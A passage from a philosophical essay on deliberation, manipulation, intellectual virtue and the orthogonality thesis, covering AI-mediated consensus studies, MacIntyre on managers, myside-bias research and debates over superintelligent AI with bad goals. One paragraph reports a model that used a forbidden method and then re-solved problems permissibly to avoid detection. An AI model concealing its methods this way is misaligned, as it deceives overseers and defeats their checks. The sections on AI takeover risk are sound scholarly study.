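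The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who could earn a bonus for winning, 56 per cent of the time. Groups also became less divided after using the machine, as the gap in size between the two sides grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five split three to two, for example, this gap is 20 points. The gap did not change when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

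The machine meets some of Habermas's conditions fairly well. It gives each member's predicted ranking equal weight, and the members never meet, so nobody can shout anyone down. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements. But the method relies on people being sincere. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants who misrepresent their opinions could distort the result.

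It is less clear that the strength of the reasons decides the outcome. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age and two do not. One candidate statement supports the change, another opposes it, and a third says that young people deserve a voice but that any reform needs care. The two opponents prefer the cautious statement to the one supporting the change. If one supporter does too, the cautious statement wins that contest three to two. It also beats the statement opposing the change, because all three supporters prefer it. The group then has a statement everyone can live with, although nobody has given a reason for it and it does not say whether 16-year-olds should vote.

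Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, although the statements from the small groups were informative. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

The participants may still have responded to reasons, even if the machine was only predicting what they would endorse. They could criticise its statements, and they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30 per cent of the rounds. The statements may have presented each side's reasons better than its members had, or they may just have made compromise feel comfortable. Researchers could investigate this by asking people which reason had changed their minds, then showing them good evidence against it. If they kept their new opinion anyway, that reason probably had not changed their minds.

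Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, uses Habermas's theory to question whether a machine should generate consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the objection is that Habermas does not say people should organise deliberation around the goal of consensus. The difference matters because people who are only trying to agree have a reason to drop an awkward point that they would have a reason to raise if they were trying to find out whether a rule is fair. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that such a system is already built on an idea of what democratic deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that "common ground" can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about. This reply is good but incomplete, because a system that optimises for endorsement will produce such an account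 only if it predicts that people will endorse it.

*Habermolt* (2026) takes automation further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a machine can mediate quickly, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Habermas would probably object that using representatives leaves out the shared process that matters most. In a passage that Monti quotes, he says that only such a process can let participants know "they have collectively become convinced of something". A person whose representative reaches an agreement without her may learn what she would have accepted, but nobody has convinced her of it.

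### Learning norms along with language

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that language models absorb human norms as they learn language. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse acknowledges a standard while claiming an exception to it. To predict how someone will continue after "I know I promised, but", a model has to represent these relations. Since words get their meaning from how people use them, the Cosmos Institute doubts that a model could learn the meanings without the norms, or remain indifferent to norms on which its competence depends. It does not claim that models decide for themselves which goals are worth pursuing. It concludes that they start with a tendency towards normal human conduct, which developers then refine.

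As evidence, it cites a March 2026 study of strategic games. In games with repeated rounds, where people reward and punish each other for earlier moves, models trained only to predict text predicted human behaviour better than models with further training, by nearly ten to one. This suggests that models learn a lot about reciprocity and retaliation from text, though someone can be very good at predicting revenge without being vengeful.

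The Cosmos Institute itself raises the main objection, that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. A language model can write the manager's honest request, her lie and the nurse's suspicious reply without accepting the norms behind any of them. The Institute answers that such a model has still internalised the normative structure that makes further training work. That may be very useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the model treats any norm as binding. Levy made a similar distinction when he suggested that psychopaths may know which acts people call wrong without believing that those acts are wrong.

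Habermas argues that lies work only where most speech is honest. This argument may be more useful for understanding language models than it was against the individual liar, because a model learns from how people speak in general, rather than from one speaker. If Habermas is right, most of the speech a model learns to imitate is probably honest, and we might expect it to imitate honest speakers unless something leads it to do otherwise. But this is only a tendency, and the Cosmos Institute concedes that a small amount of hostile training can remove a model's safeguards.

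Models also learn from liars. Among other troubling findings about Mythos, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, the Cosmos Institute reports that in rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The Cosmos Institute sees the model's misbehaviour as recognisably human corner-cutting rather than the pursuit of an alien goal. Even so, such a cover-up takes a good understanding of which methods other people will accept, just as the manager needed to know which excuses the nurse would believe.

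## MacIntyre on managers and the claim to neutral effectiveness

Habermas accepts that large organisations depend partly on strategic action. Alasdair MacIntyre is less tolerant of it in *After Virtue* (1981). He says managers claim authority on the grounds that they can achieve whatever ends their organisation has. He argues that this effectiveness is not morally neutral, because it consists largely in manipulating people, and that most of the effectiveness managers claim does not exist.

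### The manager as a character

MacIntyre calls the manager a "character", by which he means a social role that embodies a culture's moral ideas. In *Leadership After Virtue*, Sinnicks (2016) lists the Victorian characters as the public school headmaster, the explorer and the engineer, and the modern ones as the therapist, the rich aesthete and the manager.

The manager acts out emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express preferences or feelings. MacIntyre thinks this theory is wrong about what moral words mean, since "murder is wrong" does not mean "I dislike murder", but right about how people now use them. If two people both believe that no moral argument can be sound, each can only try whatever works to get the other to agree, and the difference between convincing people and manipulating them disappears.

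In a passage Moore quotes in *Re-imagining the Morality of Management*, MacIntyre says that the manager "treats ends as given, as outside his scope". The manager is concerned with technique, such as how to turn investment into profits. MacIntyre took this picture from Weber's account of bureaucracy, but he also met some managers. Beadle and Moore (2006), in *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation*, describe a 1970s project in which he put hypothetical scenarios to executives of electricity companies. He later wrote that such executives could not consider whether people should use less electricity, although they might well have thought so as parents or citizens. An earlier book of his gives the more sinister example of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and treated it as a matter of moving cargo from one place to another.

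Some critics reply that this describes middle managers at most, because senior executives do argue about what their companies are for. Moore accepts this up to a point, but he thinks financial markets in Britain and America leave executives little room. A chief executive who can choose between making biscuits and making crisps, but must raise the share price either way, is still taking an end as given.

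### Effectiveness and manipulation

According to MacIntyre, most managers think that whether they are effective is a separate question from whether their ends are good. Kant said much the same about the physician and the poisoner. MacIntyre objects that managers work mainly on people, so finding means to their ends is largely "the manipulation of human beings into compliant patterns of behaviour".

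A biscuit factory manager who has decided to close the night shift might hold "listening sessions" because workers who feel consulted are less likely to strike. She could instead show them the accounts and ask whether they see another way to save the money. The sessions may well be more effective, but only if the workers do not know their purpose. Sinnicks quotes a manager at a high-tech firm who thought that giving orders did not work, and that staff should "have the religion and not know how they got it".

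MacIntyre's contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation leaves out honest bargains, which probably account for much of what managers get people to do. A packer in a biscuit factory who takes the job because it pays well, and knows what it involves, has made such a bargain. Nobody has manipulated him or persuaded him that more biscuits are needed.

The charge also shows less than it may seem to, because even a manipulative skill can serve good or bad ends. If managing people means manipulating them, then calling a manager effective implies something about how she treats her staff, but not about what she uses the skill for. Picking pockets, for example, is not an innocent skill, yet someone could use it to take a knife from a murderer.

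MacIntyre has another argument against neutrality, which seems right and does not depend on manipulation, so it applies to honest managers too. In a 1977 paper on cost-benefit analysis, which Beadle and Moore summarise, he points out that before a manager can calculate anything, she has to make value judgements about which options to compare, whose losses to count, and how many years to look ahead. The biscuit manager may count five years of lower wages but leave out the bus route that will close when it loses its night passengers. Her spreadsheet then looks objective, although counting the bus route would have led to a different decision.

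### Four sources of unpredictability

MacIntyre thinks that to control an organisation, a manager would need to know what will happen if she does one thing rather than another. He thinks this knowledge would have to consist of law-like generalisations such as natural scientists have, and that social scientists have not discovered any. He concludes that managers only pretend to have this expertise, and that "the most effective bureaucrat is the best actor."

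This is consistent with the charge of manipulation. A manager who can manipulate people is effective at getting them to go along with a plan, but the plan can still fail. The pretence of expertise may even be how she persuades them, if they obey her because they think she knows what will happen.

MacIntyre gives four reasons why social life will always be partly unpredictable. The first is that people invent new concepts. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* repeats his example of the wheel. Anyone who predicted its invention in detail would have had to say what a wheel was, and so would have invented it. Similarly, a company can predict that a rival will come up with a new product, but it cannot plan for a specific product that nobody has thought of yet.

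People also cannot predict their own choices before they have made them. A director who has not decided which of two factories to close cannot forecast which town will lose its jobs. A consultant who knows her well might be able to. But the consultant has undecided choices of his own, including whether to tell her what he expects, and these may affect what she does. So nobody can fully predict events they are taking part in.

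Social life is also unpredictable because it resembles a game in which the players have reasons to mislead each other. If two bakeries bid for a contract to supply schools, each wants to guess the other's price and hide its own. Once one can predict the other's bids, the other has a reason to change how it bids. Unlike chess players, the bakeries may not know who else is playing or what everyone is trying to win.

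The last source is pure chance. In 1702, William III of England died after his horse stumbled, reportedly on a molehill. His ministers could not have predicted this from any theory of monarchy.

According to Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, MacIntyre accepts that some things are predictable: people keep to schedules, there are statistical regularities, and nature and social conditions have known effects. A factory manager can be fairly sure that most of her staff will arrive by eight, and that more of them will be ill in January than in June.

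MacIntyre had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists could not find scientific explanations because their subject lacks the right kind of predictability. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, pointing out that it would rule out social science altogether. MacIntyre could accept that consequence, at least if "science" means something like physics. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought unpredictability was only a symptom of the fact that many human events partly consist in how people interpret themselves. This helps explain why manipulation so often stops working. For example, staff may work harder for a manager who asks after their children, but stop doing so when they hear that she learned to ask on a course.

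### Forecasts and textile mills

Some of MacIntyre's evidence comes from economics. According to Sinnicks, he claimed that economic forecasts made with the most advanced methods did worse than very simple ones, such as assuming that the next six months would resemble the last. In a larger study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly found that simple rules extrapolating from recent trends did better, on average, than the predictions of 284 political and economic experts. In later forecasting tournaments, however, he found that some volunteers were consistently better than others at predicting world events, mostly over periods of a year or less. Forecasting therefore seems to be a real skill, but only over short periods.

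Bad forecasting does not show that managers are ineffective, because people can often control things they cannot predict. A gardener who does not know whether it will rain next week can keep her tomatoes alive by checking the soil every morning and watering it when it is dry.

The best direct evidence about managers comes from *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised experiment in 28 plants belonging to 17 Indian textile firms. Consultants from an international firm diagnosed how each experimental plant was run, then spent four months helping a randomly chosen group of plants carry out their recommendations. The control plants received only the diagnosis. The recommended practices were mostly simple, such as recording defects and machine downtime, tracking stock, and holding daily meetings.

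Productivity in the plants that received the full help rose 17 per cent in the first year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, quality defects fell about a third and stocks about a sixth, and annual profits rose about $325,000. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at the normal price, so it would have paid for itself in roughly nine months. Within three years, the firms that received it had opened more plants.

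Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they still used far more of these practices than the control plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

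These results are hard to reconcile with MacIntyre's statement that managerial effectiveness is a "moral fiction". They do not contradict his argument about laws, because it is only a statistical regularity that mills like these usually do better if someone records the defects, and he allows for such regularities. But they suggest that he set the standard too high, since a doctor who knows that a drug cures nine patients in ten has useful knowledge even if she cannot predict which patients it will fail to cure.

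The mills also give some support to MacIntyre, because the people running them had authority without the relevant knowledge. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that firms were often unaware of practices such as daily factory meetings, and apparently did not believe that simpler ones, such as measuring defects, would be profitable. Competition had not forced these firms out of business, and it took an experiment to find out how much the practices were worth. Sinnicks quotes Jim Manzi's view that social science *without* experiments cannot yet make useful, reliable and non-obvious predictions about most proposed policies.

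MacIntyre expected managers to reply that they claim only modest competence. He answered that modest competence could never justify how much power they have. If a mill manager shows that she can cut defects by a third, for example, that is a good reason to let her reorganise the weaving shed, but a much weaker reason to let her decide whether the town keeps its mill.

### Playing for candy

The experiment measured output, defects and profit. MacIntyre would say that this list leaves out some of the most important goods, and he explains what he means with a story about chess.

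MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child also has every reason to cheat when it is safe. If moving a piece while MacIntyre is out of the room raises the chance of winning from 30 to 90 per cent, the expected reward rises from 65 to 95 cents' worth.

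In time, the child may come to value things that only chess and similar games can provide, such as a certain kind of analytical skill. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to a practice. A child who plays for them gains nothing by cheating, because winning that way does not involve the skill. A practice, such as chess, farming or physics, is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who pursue those standards also extend their idea of what is worth achieving. People can get external goods, such as money, power and status, in many other ways. MacIntyre thinks only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods.

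The child acquires a new final end without deducing it from an old one or simply choosing it. This is a better account of how people come to value things than Weber's picture of choosing between warring gods. But it does not show that what people learn to value is worth valuing. A gang of forgers might have high standards and take pride in a perfect banknote, and MacIntyre himself allows that some practices may be evil.

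Practices need institutions, as chess needs clubs. MacIntyre thinks institutions are necessarily concerned with external goods and always liable to corrupt the practices they support, unless the people in them have virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness. A manager who can only pursue external goods is like the child who plays chess for candy. MacIntyre later acknowledged that managers need not be like this. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* quotes his praise for managers in the early days of the BBC, who gave programme makers the space and resources to pursue ends they shared.

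The Indian mills may have gained internal goods as well as external ones, since a good weaver also wants cloth without flaws. But a mill could reduce defects by explaining the problem to the weavers and asking for their ideas, or by frightening them with rumours of closure, and the productivity figures might be the same. So even if Bloom and colleagues have shown that managers can be effective, they have not answered the charge that managers manipulate people. Researchers could test this charge by telling the weavers exactly why their managers had introduced each practice and seeing whether the weavers still cooperated.

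### Whether anyone is skilled at means in general

Horkheimer feared that modern people had made reason into a very efficient instrument, but MacIntyre suspects that much of this efficiency is pretended. If he is right, the separability claim is affected, because Aristotle's cleverness is supposed to work for *any* target. The embezzling accountant showed that he could deceive one set of auditors in two years of trying, not that he could run a hospital or win an election. Perhaps what people call cleverness is a collection of skills that each work in particular settings, helped by luck.

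MacIntyre's argument does not establish this, however, because it shows at most that nobody can reliably control social life. Someone could still be better than most people at reaching a wide range of ends. She might notice sooner when a plan was failing, or keep more alternatives open, and neither ability requires laws of human behaviour. A wicked person who plans superbly in just one field is also enough to support the first half of the separability claim, so the skill need not be perfectly general.

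MacIntyre's doubts about expertise also give no support to the inclusion claim. Even if no human being has a general skill at reaching ends, it does not follow that anyone who had it would be wise. A manager who acquired the knowledge that MacIntyre thinks impossible, and could foresee how her staff would respond to every word, might use it to run the factory justly. She would also be better able than any real manager to manipulate the workers into thinking that closing the night shift had been their idea.

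## Does good thinking require caring about truth?

Anyone with a general skill at achieving ends would need accurate beliefs about many things. Some philosophers think that a good thinker must also *care* about having accurate beliefs. If they are right, even Aristotle's clever villain needs at least one admirable character trait.

### Abilities and traits

Virtue epistemology is an approach to the theory of knowledge that starts from what makes someone a good thinker. Virtue epistemologists use "intellectual virtue" in two main senses. Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco use it for any reliable ability to reach the truth, such as good eyesight, good memory or sound inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes Sosa's definition of a competence as, roughly, a disposition that makes success at least highly likely in normal conditions.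 A woman who can tell a blackbird's song from a thrush's nine times out of ten has such a competence, even if she has no interest in birds.

Linda Zagzebski, James Montmarquet and Jason Baehr use the term for character traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Brogaard explains in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that, for Zagzebski, a virtue includes both a characteristic motive and reliable success in achieving its aim. The motive in an intellectual virtue is to be in touch with reality by knowing or understanding it. The woman would show a virtue of this kind if she replayed her recordings because she suspected that her hopes had influenced which birds she thought she heard.

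On Zagzebski's account, caring about truth is not enough. In *Responses* (2000), she says that a man who means to be kind but is so inept that he keeps hurting people lacks the virtue of kindness. By the same reasoning, someone who loves truth but is usually wrong lacks intellectual virtue.

Both camps appeal to Aristotle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Zagzebski models intellectual virtues on Aristotle's account of the moral virtues, while reliabilists reply that he thought of intellectual virtues mainly as abilities to reach the truth.

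Greco objects that a person with a reliable mind can know things without any special motive. Zagzebski answers that "machine-like reliability" is not enough for knowledge. In her view, someone who produces right answers but can say nothing about how she reached them does not know them. Zagzebski is less sure about a mathematical genius who never seems to exercise intellectual virtue, but she suspects the genius has unusual virtues rather than none. She adds that her theory is about human knowledge, and that other intelligent species might have different virtues.

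Greco also suggests that if people do become reliable by acquiring these traits, this is a fact about "the mechanics of cognition" and not about what knowledge is. The mechanics matter more for the question of whether bad people can reason well. If the embezzling accountant had a colleague who could always say which invoices the auditors would check, he would not care whether philosophers called this knowledge, but it would matter if nobody could become so reliable without loving truth.

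### The argument for a motive

Zagzebski says that people would not count open-mindedness or thoroughness as virtues unless they thought these traits led to truth. Someone who agrees might argue that good reasoning depends on the motive behind them:

1. Answering hard questions takes effort, such as collecting evidence and checking it.
2. The evidence sometimes supports a conclusion that the reasoner does not want.
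3. People make this effort, and accept unwelcome conclusions, only if something motivates them to.
4. Only caring about truth for its own sake motivates them reliably.
5. So only people who care about truth for its own sake reason reliably about hard questions.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held a similar view about induction, which is reasoning from a sample to a general conclusion. He thought a rogue might be as good as an honest man at the reasoning found in the old logic books, but that induction requires honesty. This is plausible, because a person who generalises from samples has many chances to favour the ones he likes. He can stop counting when the total suits him, or find a reason to discard an awkward case.

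Steps 1 to 3 are hard to deny, so the argument depends on step 4.

### A detective and a propagandist

Suppose a private detective cares only about money. An insurer will pay him $6,000 for the name of the person who set fire to a warehouse, if fingerprints later confirm it. After a week he is 80 per cent sure that it was the owner's brother, whom he dislikes. Checking the brother's alibi would take two more days and raise his chance of giving the right name to 95 per cent. That would add $900 to his expected payment, so he will check unless he can earn more from other work in those two days. If the alibi holds, he will look for another suspect, because he wants to be paid.

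The detective wants the truth, but only as a means. Brogaard argues that although Sosa starts from abilities, he has to accept that the higher grades of knowledge involve a motive to reach the truth. At these grades, people must judge whether conditions are good enough for them to trust their own judgement. A dark blue car can look black at dusk, so a careful witness may report seeing a car but not say what colour it was. This seems to require aiming at truth, but the detective can do that just as carefully for his fee, as an archer can aim at a target to win a prize.

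A propagandist who wants voters to fear a minority is a harder case. He tests forty slogans on small groups, drops his own favourite when it fails, and pays an assistant to look for mistakes in his surveys. He takes great care to find out what people will believe, but doesn't care whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jason Kawall's distinction between intellectual virtues that help a person understand things, such as intellectual courage, and those that help other people understand them, such as honesty. The propagandist may have plenty of intellectual courage but no honesty. Kawall says that someone who attends only to his own understanding may be deficient as a member of a community. Such a deficiency is a good reason not to believe the propagandist, but it doesn't suggest that he has misjudged his audience.

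Both men are counterexamples to step 4, at least within their own line of work.

### Errors that cost nothing

A defender of instrumental reason can generalise from the detective. Almost any goal gives people a reason to want accurate beliefs, since they are more likely to reach it if they know the obstacles and which means will work. So a good planner need not value truth for its own sake.

This reply gives a reason for accuracy only where an error would hinder the goal. Suppose the insurer will instead pay for the name of anyone a jury will convict. If the detective expects a jury to convict the brother, guilty or not, he gains nothing by checking the alibi and has some reason not to. The propagandist likewise has little reason to find out whether his claims about the minority are true, and may come to believe them.

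Forming accurate beliefs can sometimes leave a person worse off. A woman whose friends all support the same party could spend a month studying trade policy and change her mind. Her vote would almost certainly not affect the election, but she might lose her friends. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, point out that many theories based on the advantages and disadvantages of holding a belief imply that favouring one's own side can be rational. If so, thinking badly may sometimes be instrumentally rational.

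People also have to judge in advance which errors will harm their interests, and they can get this wrong. The detective might frame the brother without realising that the real arsonist plans to burn down the detective's own office next. Someone who cares about truth in general doesn't need to foresee every such case, so the motive is useful even to a selfish person. That doesn't make it necessary, because a detective without it may still solve more cases than most of his rivals, even though he will make some mistakes that a lover of truth would avoid.

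### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to seek and judge evidence in ways that favour what one wants to be true. In one experiment, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some Americans that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other participants were given the same figure for an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent participants were just as biased as the rest.

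Many of the early studies used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population. Dan Kahan and colleagues had also reported that people who are good with numbers are more biased on political questions. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested this on 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans. They showed each person a table of results from a study of a policy such as gun control, and asked whether the policy had made things better or worse.

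The tables were easy to misread. For example, crime might have fallen in 150 of the 200 cities that passed a law, and in 45 of the 50 that did not. The larger number makes the law look successful, but crime fell in only 75 per cent of the cities with the law and 90 per cent of those without it. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Their prior beliefs did not fully explain this advantage, which was still 8.1 points after the researchers allowed for them. People who were better with numbers gave more correct answers, whether or not the answers suited their politics, but they were just as biased as other participants.

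*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. The participants answered sixteen questions, mostly about divisive subjects such as immigration and climate change, and took a reasoning test of twelve puzzles. They were 18 points more accurate when the truth suited their opinions. Each extra puzzle solved went with a quiz score about 1.1 points higher, or about 13 points for all twelve, which is less than the effect of bias. Overall, people who solved more puzzles were no less biased. However, more educated people were more biased about science and public health but less biased about immigration.

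Two experiments in *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) also fit this pattern. People who were better at evaluating scientific evidence described flawed studies more accurately than others did, but their own beliefs biased them just as much.

So ability helps people to find the truth, even when it is unwelcome, but does little to stop them from favouring their own side. This gives some support to step 3 of the argument, since ability alone does not make people as ready to accept unwelcome conclusions as welcome ones. It also suggests that something besides intelligence matters to good thinking, but does not show that this is a love of truth. If it were, people who care more about truth should be less biased, and the evidence for that is mixed.

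Stanovich and Toplak have spent decades measuring actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs. People who score high on their questionnaire are less superstitious and avoid many common errors of reasoning, but they show no less myside bias. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues asked 274 people to judge political headlines and 222 to judge claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both studies, open-minded people were better at telling true claims from false ones. But neither open-mindedness nor intellectual humility (a readiness to admit one may be wrong) was reliably associated with less bias.

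Other results are more encouraging. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, reports a study by Shauna Bowes that found less of this bias in people with more intellectual humility. Kahan and colleagues found in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* that curiosity about science seems to counteract political bias. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, curious people were more willing to face surprising information that went against their politics. Curiosity is probably closer to a love of truth than open-mindedness is, because someone can approve of considering both sides without much wanting to know which is right. But these findings are correlations, and they don't show that good reasoning requires curiosity.

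The questionnaires may also measure the wrong thing. A man can sincerely agree that people should consider evidence against their opinions but never do it when the subject is his own political party. Stanovich and Toplak add that people who are very biased on one subject are often not very biased on another, so the bias seems to depend more on the belief than on the person. It is strongest for convictions, which are emotional and can't be settled by simple observation. The accountant might therefore think very one-sidedly about whether the pensioners deserve their money but quite clearly about which invoices the auditors will check.

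This research also doesn't refute the instrumental reply, because the participants had little at stake. Cefala and colleagues paid one euro or pound per correct answer but counted only two of the sixteen questions, so a correct answer was worth about 12 cents on average. The detective stood to gain $900 by checking an alibi. Researchers could test whether money can replace a love of truth by offering some participants a hundred times as much and seeing whether the 18-point gap shrinks.

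### Love of truth and love of the good

Suppose step 4 is true after all, and nobody can reason really well without caring about truth for its own sake. This would be a version of the dependence claim. A person whose only final end was money could not then be a first-rate reasoner, but someone who loved both money and truth still might be.

Zagzebski classes the intellectual virtues among the moral virtues, but on her account their motives differ. Other moral virtues move people to bring about morally worthwhile ends, while intellectual virtues move them to seek contact with reality. Someone can have the second motive without the first, so a good thinker isn't necessarily on the way to being a good person. A toxicologist might want above all to understand how a certain poison stops the heart. She repeats experiments that seem to confirm her theory, thanks colleagues who find mistakes, and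 publishes results that embarrass her. Her love of truth is also part of the reason she kills prisoners by testing the poison on them, since animals would give her a less accurate answer.

A defender of Zagzebski might reply that the toxicologist does not love truth enough, since she has never asked whether her experiments are morally wrong. If there are truths about which ends are worth pursuing, someone who loved truth in general would want to know those too. This reply assumes that there are such truths, which Hume would deny, and that honest inquiry would find them. Moreover, good thinking in a particular field does not require a love of truth in general, because a person can be a superb toxicologist without being curious about ethics or medieval music.

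Even if she did inquire, and concluded on excellent evidence that the experiments were wrong, reaching that conclusion would be enough to satisfy her love of truth. She would stop the experiments only if she also cared about the prisoners, or about doing what is right.

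## The argument over intelligent machines with bad goals

The toxicologist could learn that her experiments were wrong and carry on with them. Philosophers have argued over whether a machine far more intelligent than any human being could do the same. Many who fear such machines rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is the second premise of the standard argument as Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out:

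1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could drive humanity to extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. Premise 1 concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Premise 2 concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill in reaching given goals. The argument needs "intelligence" to have the same meaning throughout, and Müller and Cannon argue that it fails with either meaning.

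They think premise 2 is no longer credible if both premises concern general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes revise them. A machine that exceeded humans in virtually every domain could do this too, so someone would have to explain why it would keep making paperclips.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1. A chess program can beat any human while knowing nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it cannot win without electricity. They call this moving between frames and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. A parent does it when she lets her young child win, because she sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon ask why a Go program that could think of robbing a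 bank to bribe its opponent should be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

The line is less arbitrary than it looks. A purely instrumental reasoner has a reason to think about the electricity supply, which affects how many games the program wins, but no reason to think about the dishonour of winning by bribery, which does not affect that number. Müller and Cannon deny that a highly capable instrumental AI would be a superintelligence, but they concede that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

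Their evidence from human beings is weak too. People sometimes revise bad goals, which shows that general intelligence makes revision possible but doesn't show that it makes revision inevitable. The embezzling accountant is generally intelligent and can ask whether luxury is worth the pensioners' misery. Perhaps he did ask and bought the yacht anyway.

### Why an agent might keep a bad goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to keep the goal in nearly every case. Suppose a machine wants only to make paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and none by changing it, it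 will keep its goal. The exceptions are strange cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal would never have been making paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. But if a goal that an agent gives up on reflection doesn't count as final, then by definition reflection never changes final goals. The definition leaves open how many intelligent machines would have goals that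 rigid.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates understanding morality from caring about it. He allows that a superintelligence might answer every question about what it ought to do better than any human, and write excellent ethics papers, while wanting only paperclips. It might also be able to revise its goals but have no motive to. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side and make his present team less likely to win, so by the standard of his present goal he ought not to change it.

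But people regularly change their final goals. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be like a basic drive, such as the drive for food or oxygen, which people do not revise. This comparison is doubtful, because MacIntyre's child acquired a new final goal by learning to love chess, and loving chess is not much like hunger. Dung also answers that machines, unlike people, may simply not revise their final goals, and that possibility is enough for his argument.

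Dung's defence depends on the explicit premise that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the machine already has. This is close to Hume's view of reason. Müller and Cannon reject the premise because they think an agent could drop a goal after seeing that it was not worth having. They assume that a machine could discover by reflection that some goals are better than others, and that this discovery would change what it does. They note that a defender of the standard argument could deny that any goal is better than any other, but object that extinction would then be bad only by the defender's own ethics. Dung does not need to deny that some goals are better than others, since he can agree that killing everyone is objectively wrong and say that the machine might not care.

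Müller and Cannon have more to prove than Dung does. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so Dung needs only one possible mind that works the way Hume thought all minds do. Müller and Cannon need to show that no generally intelligent mind could work that way. They could define a generally intelligent mind as one whose final goals can be changed by good reasons, which would be a version of the inclusion claim. But people who fear intelligent machines could then use another word and restate their argument about a machine that matched a generally intelligent mind at everything else.

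### Moral judgements that do not motivate

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. R. M. Hare held a version of it. Dung discusses a 2018 argument, also by Häggström, that combines internalism with the assumptions that there are objective moral truths and that people can know them. On these assumptions, a superintelligence would know those truths and so be motivated to act morally. The assumptions are respectable. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, though Dung thinks that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second.

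Many internalists say only that a psychologically normal or practically rational person would be motivated by their moral judgements, and a machine may be neither. Dung's main reply also works against the stricter version. He says that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about behaviour. Internalists know that a professor of ethics might give superb advice and be unmoved by it. They say, as Hare did, that she does not really mean her "ought". Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this could happen and conclude that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement.

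A machine with bad goals does not need moral knowledge to plan, and neither does the person Socrates would call ignorant. This is a reply to the objection that such a machine lacks moral knowledge and so is not superintelligent.

### Railton on evidence and ethics

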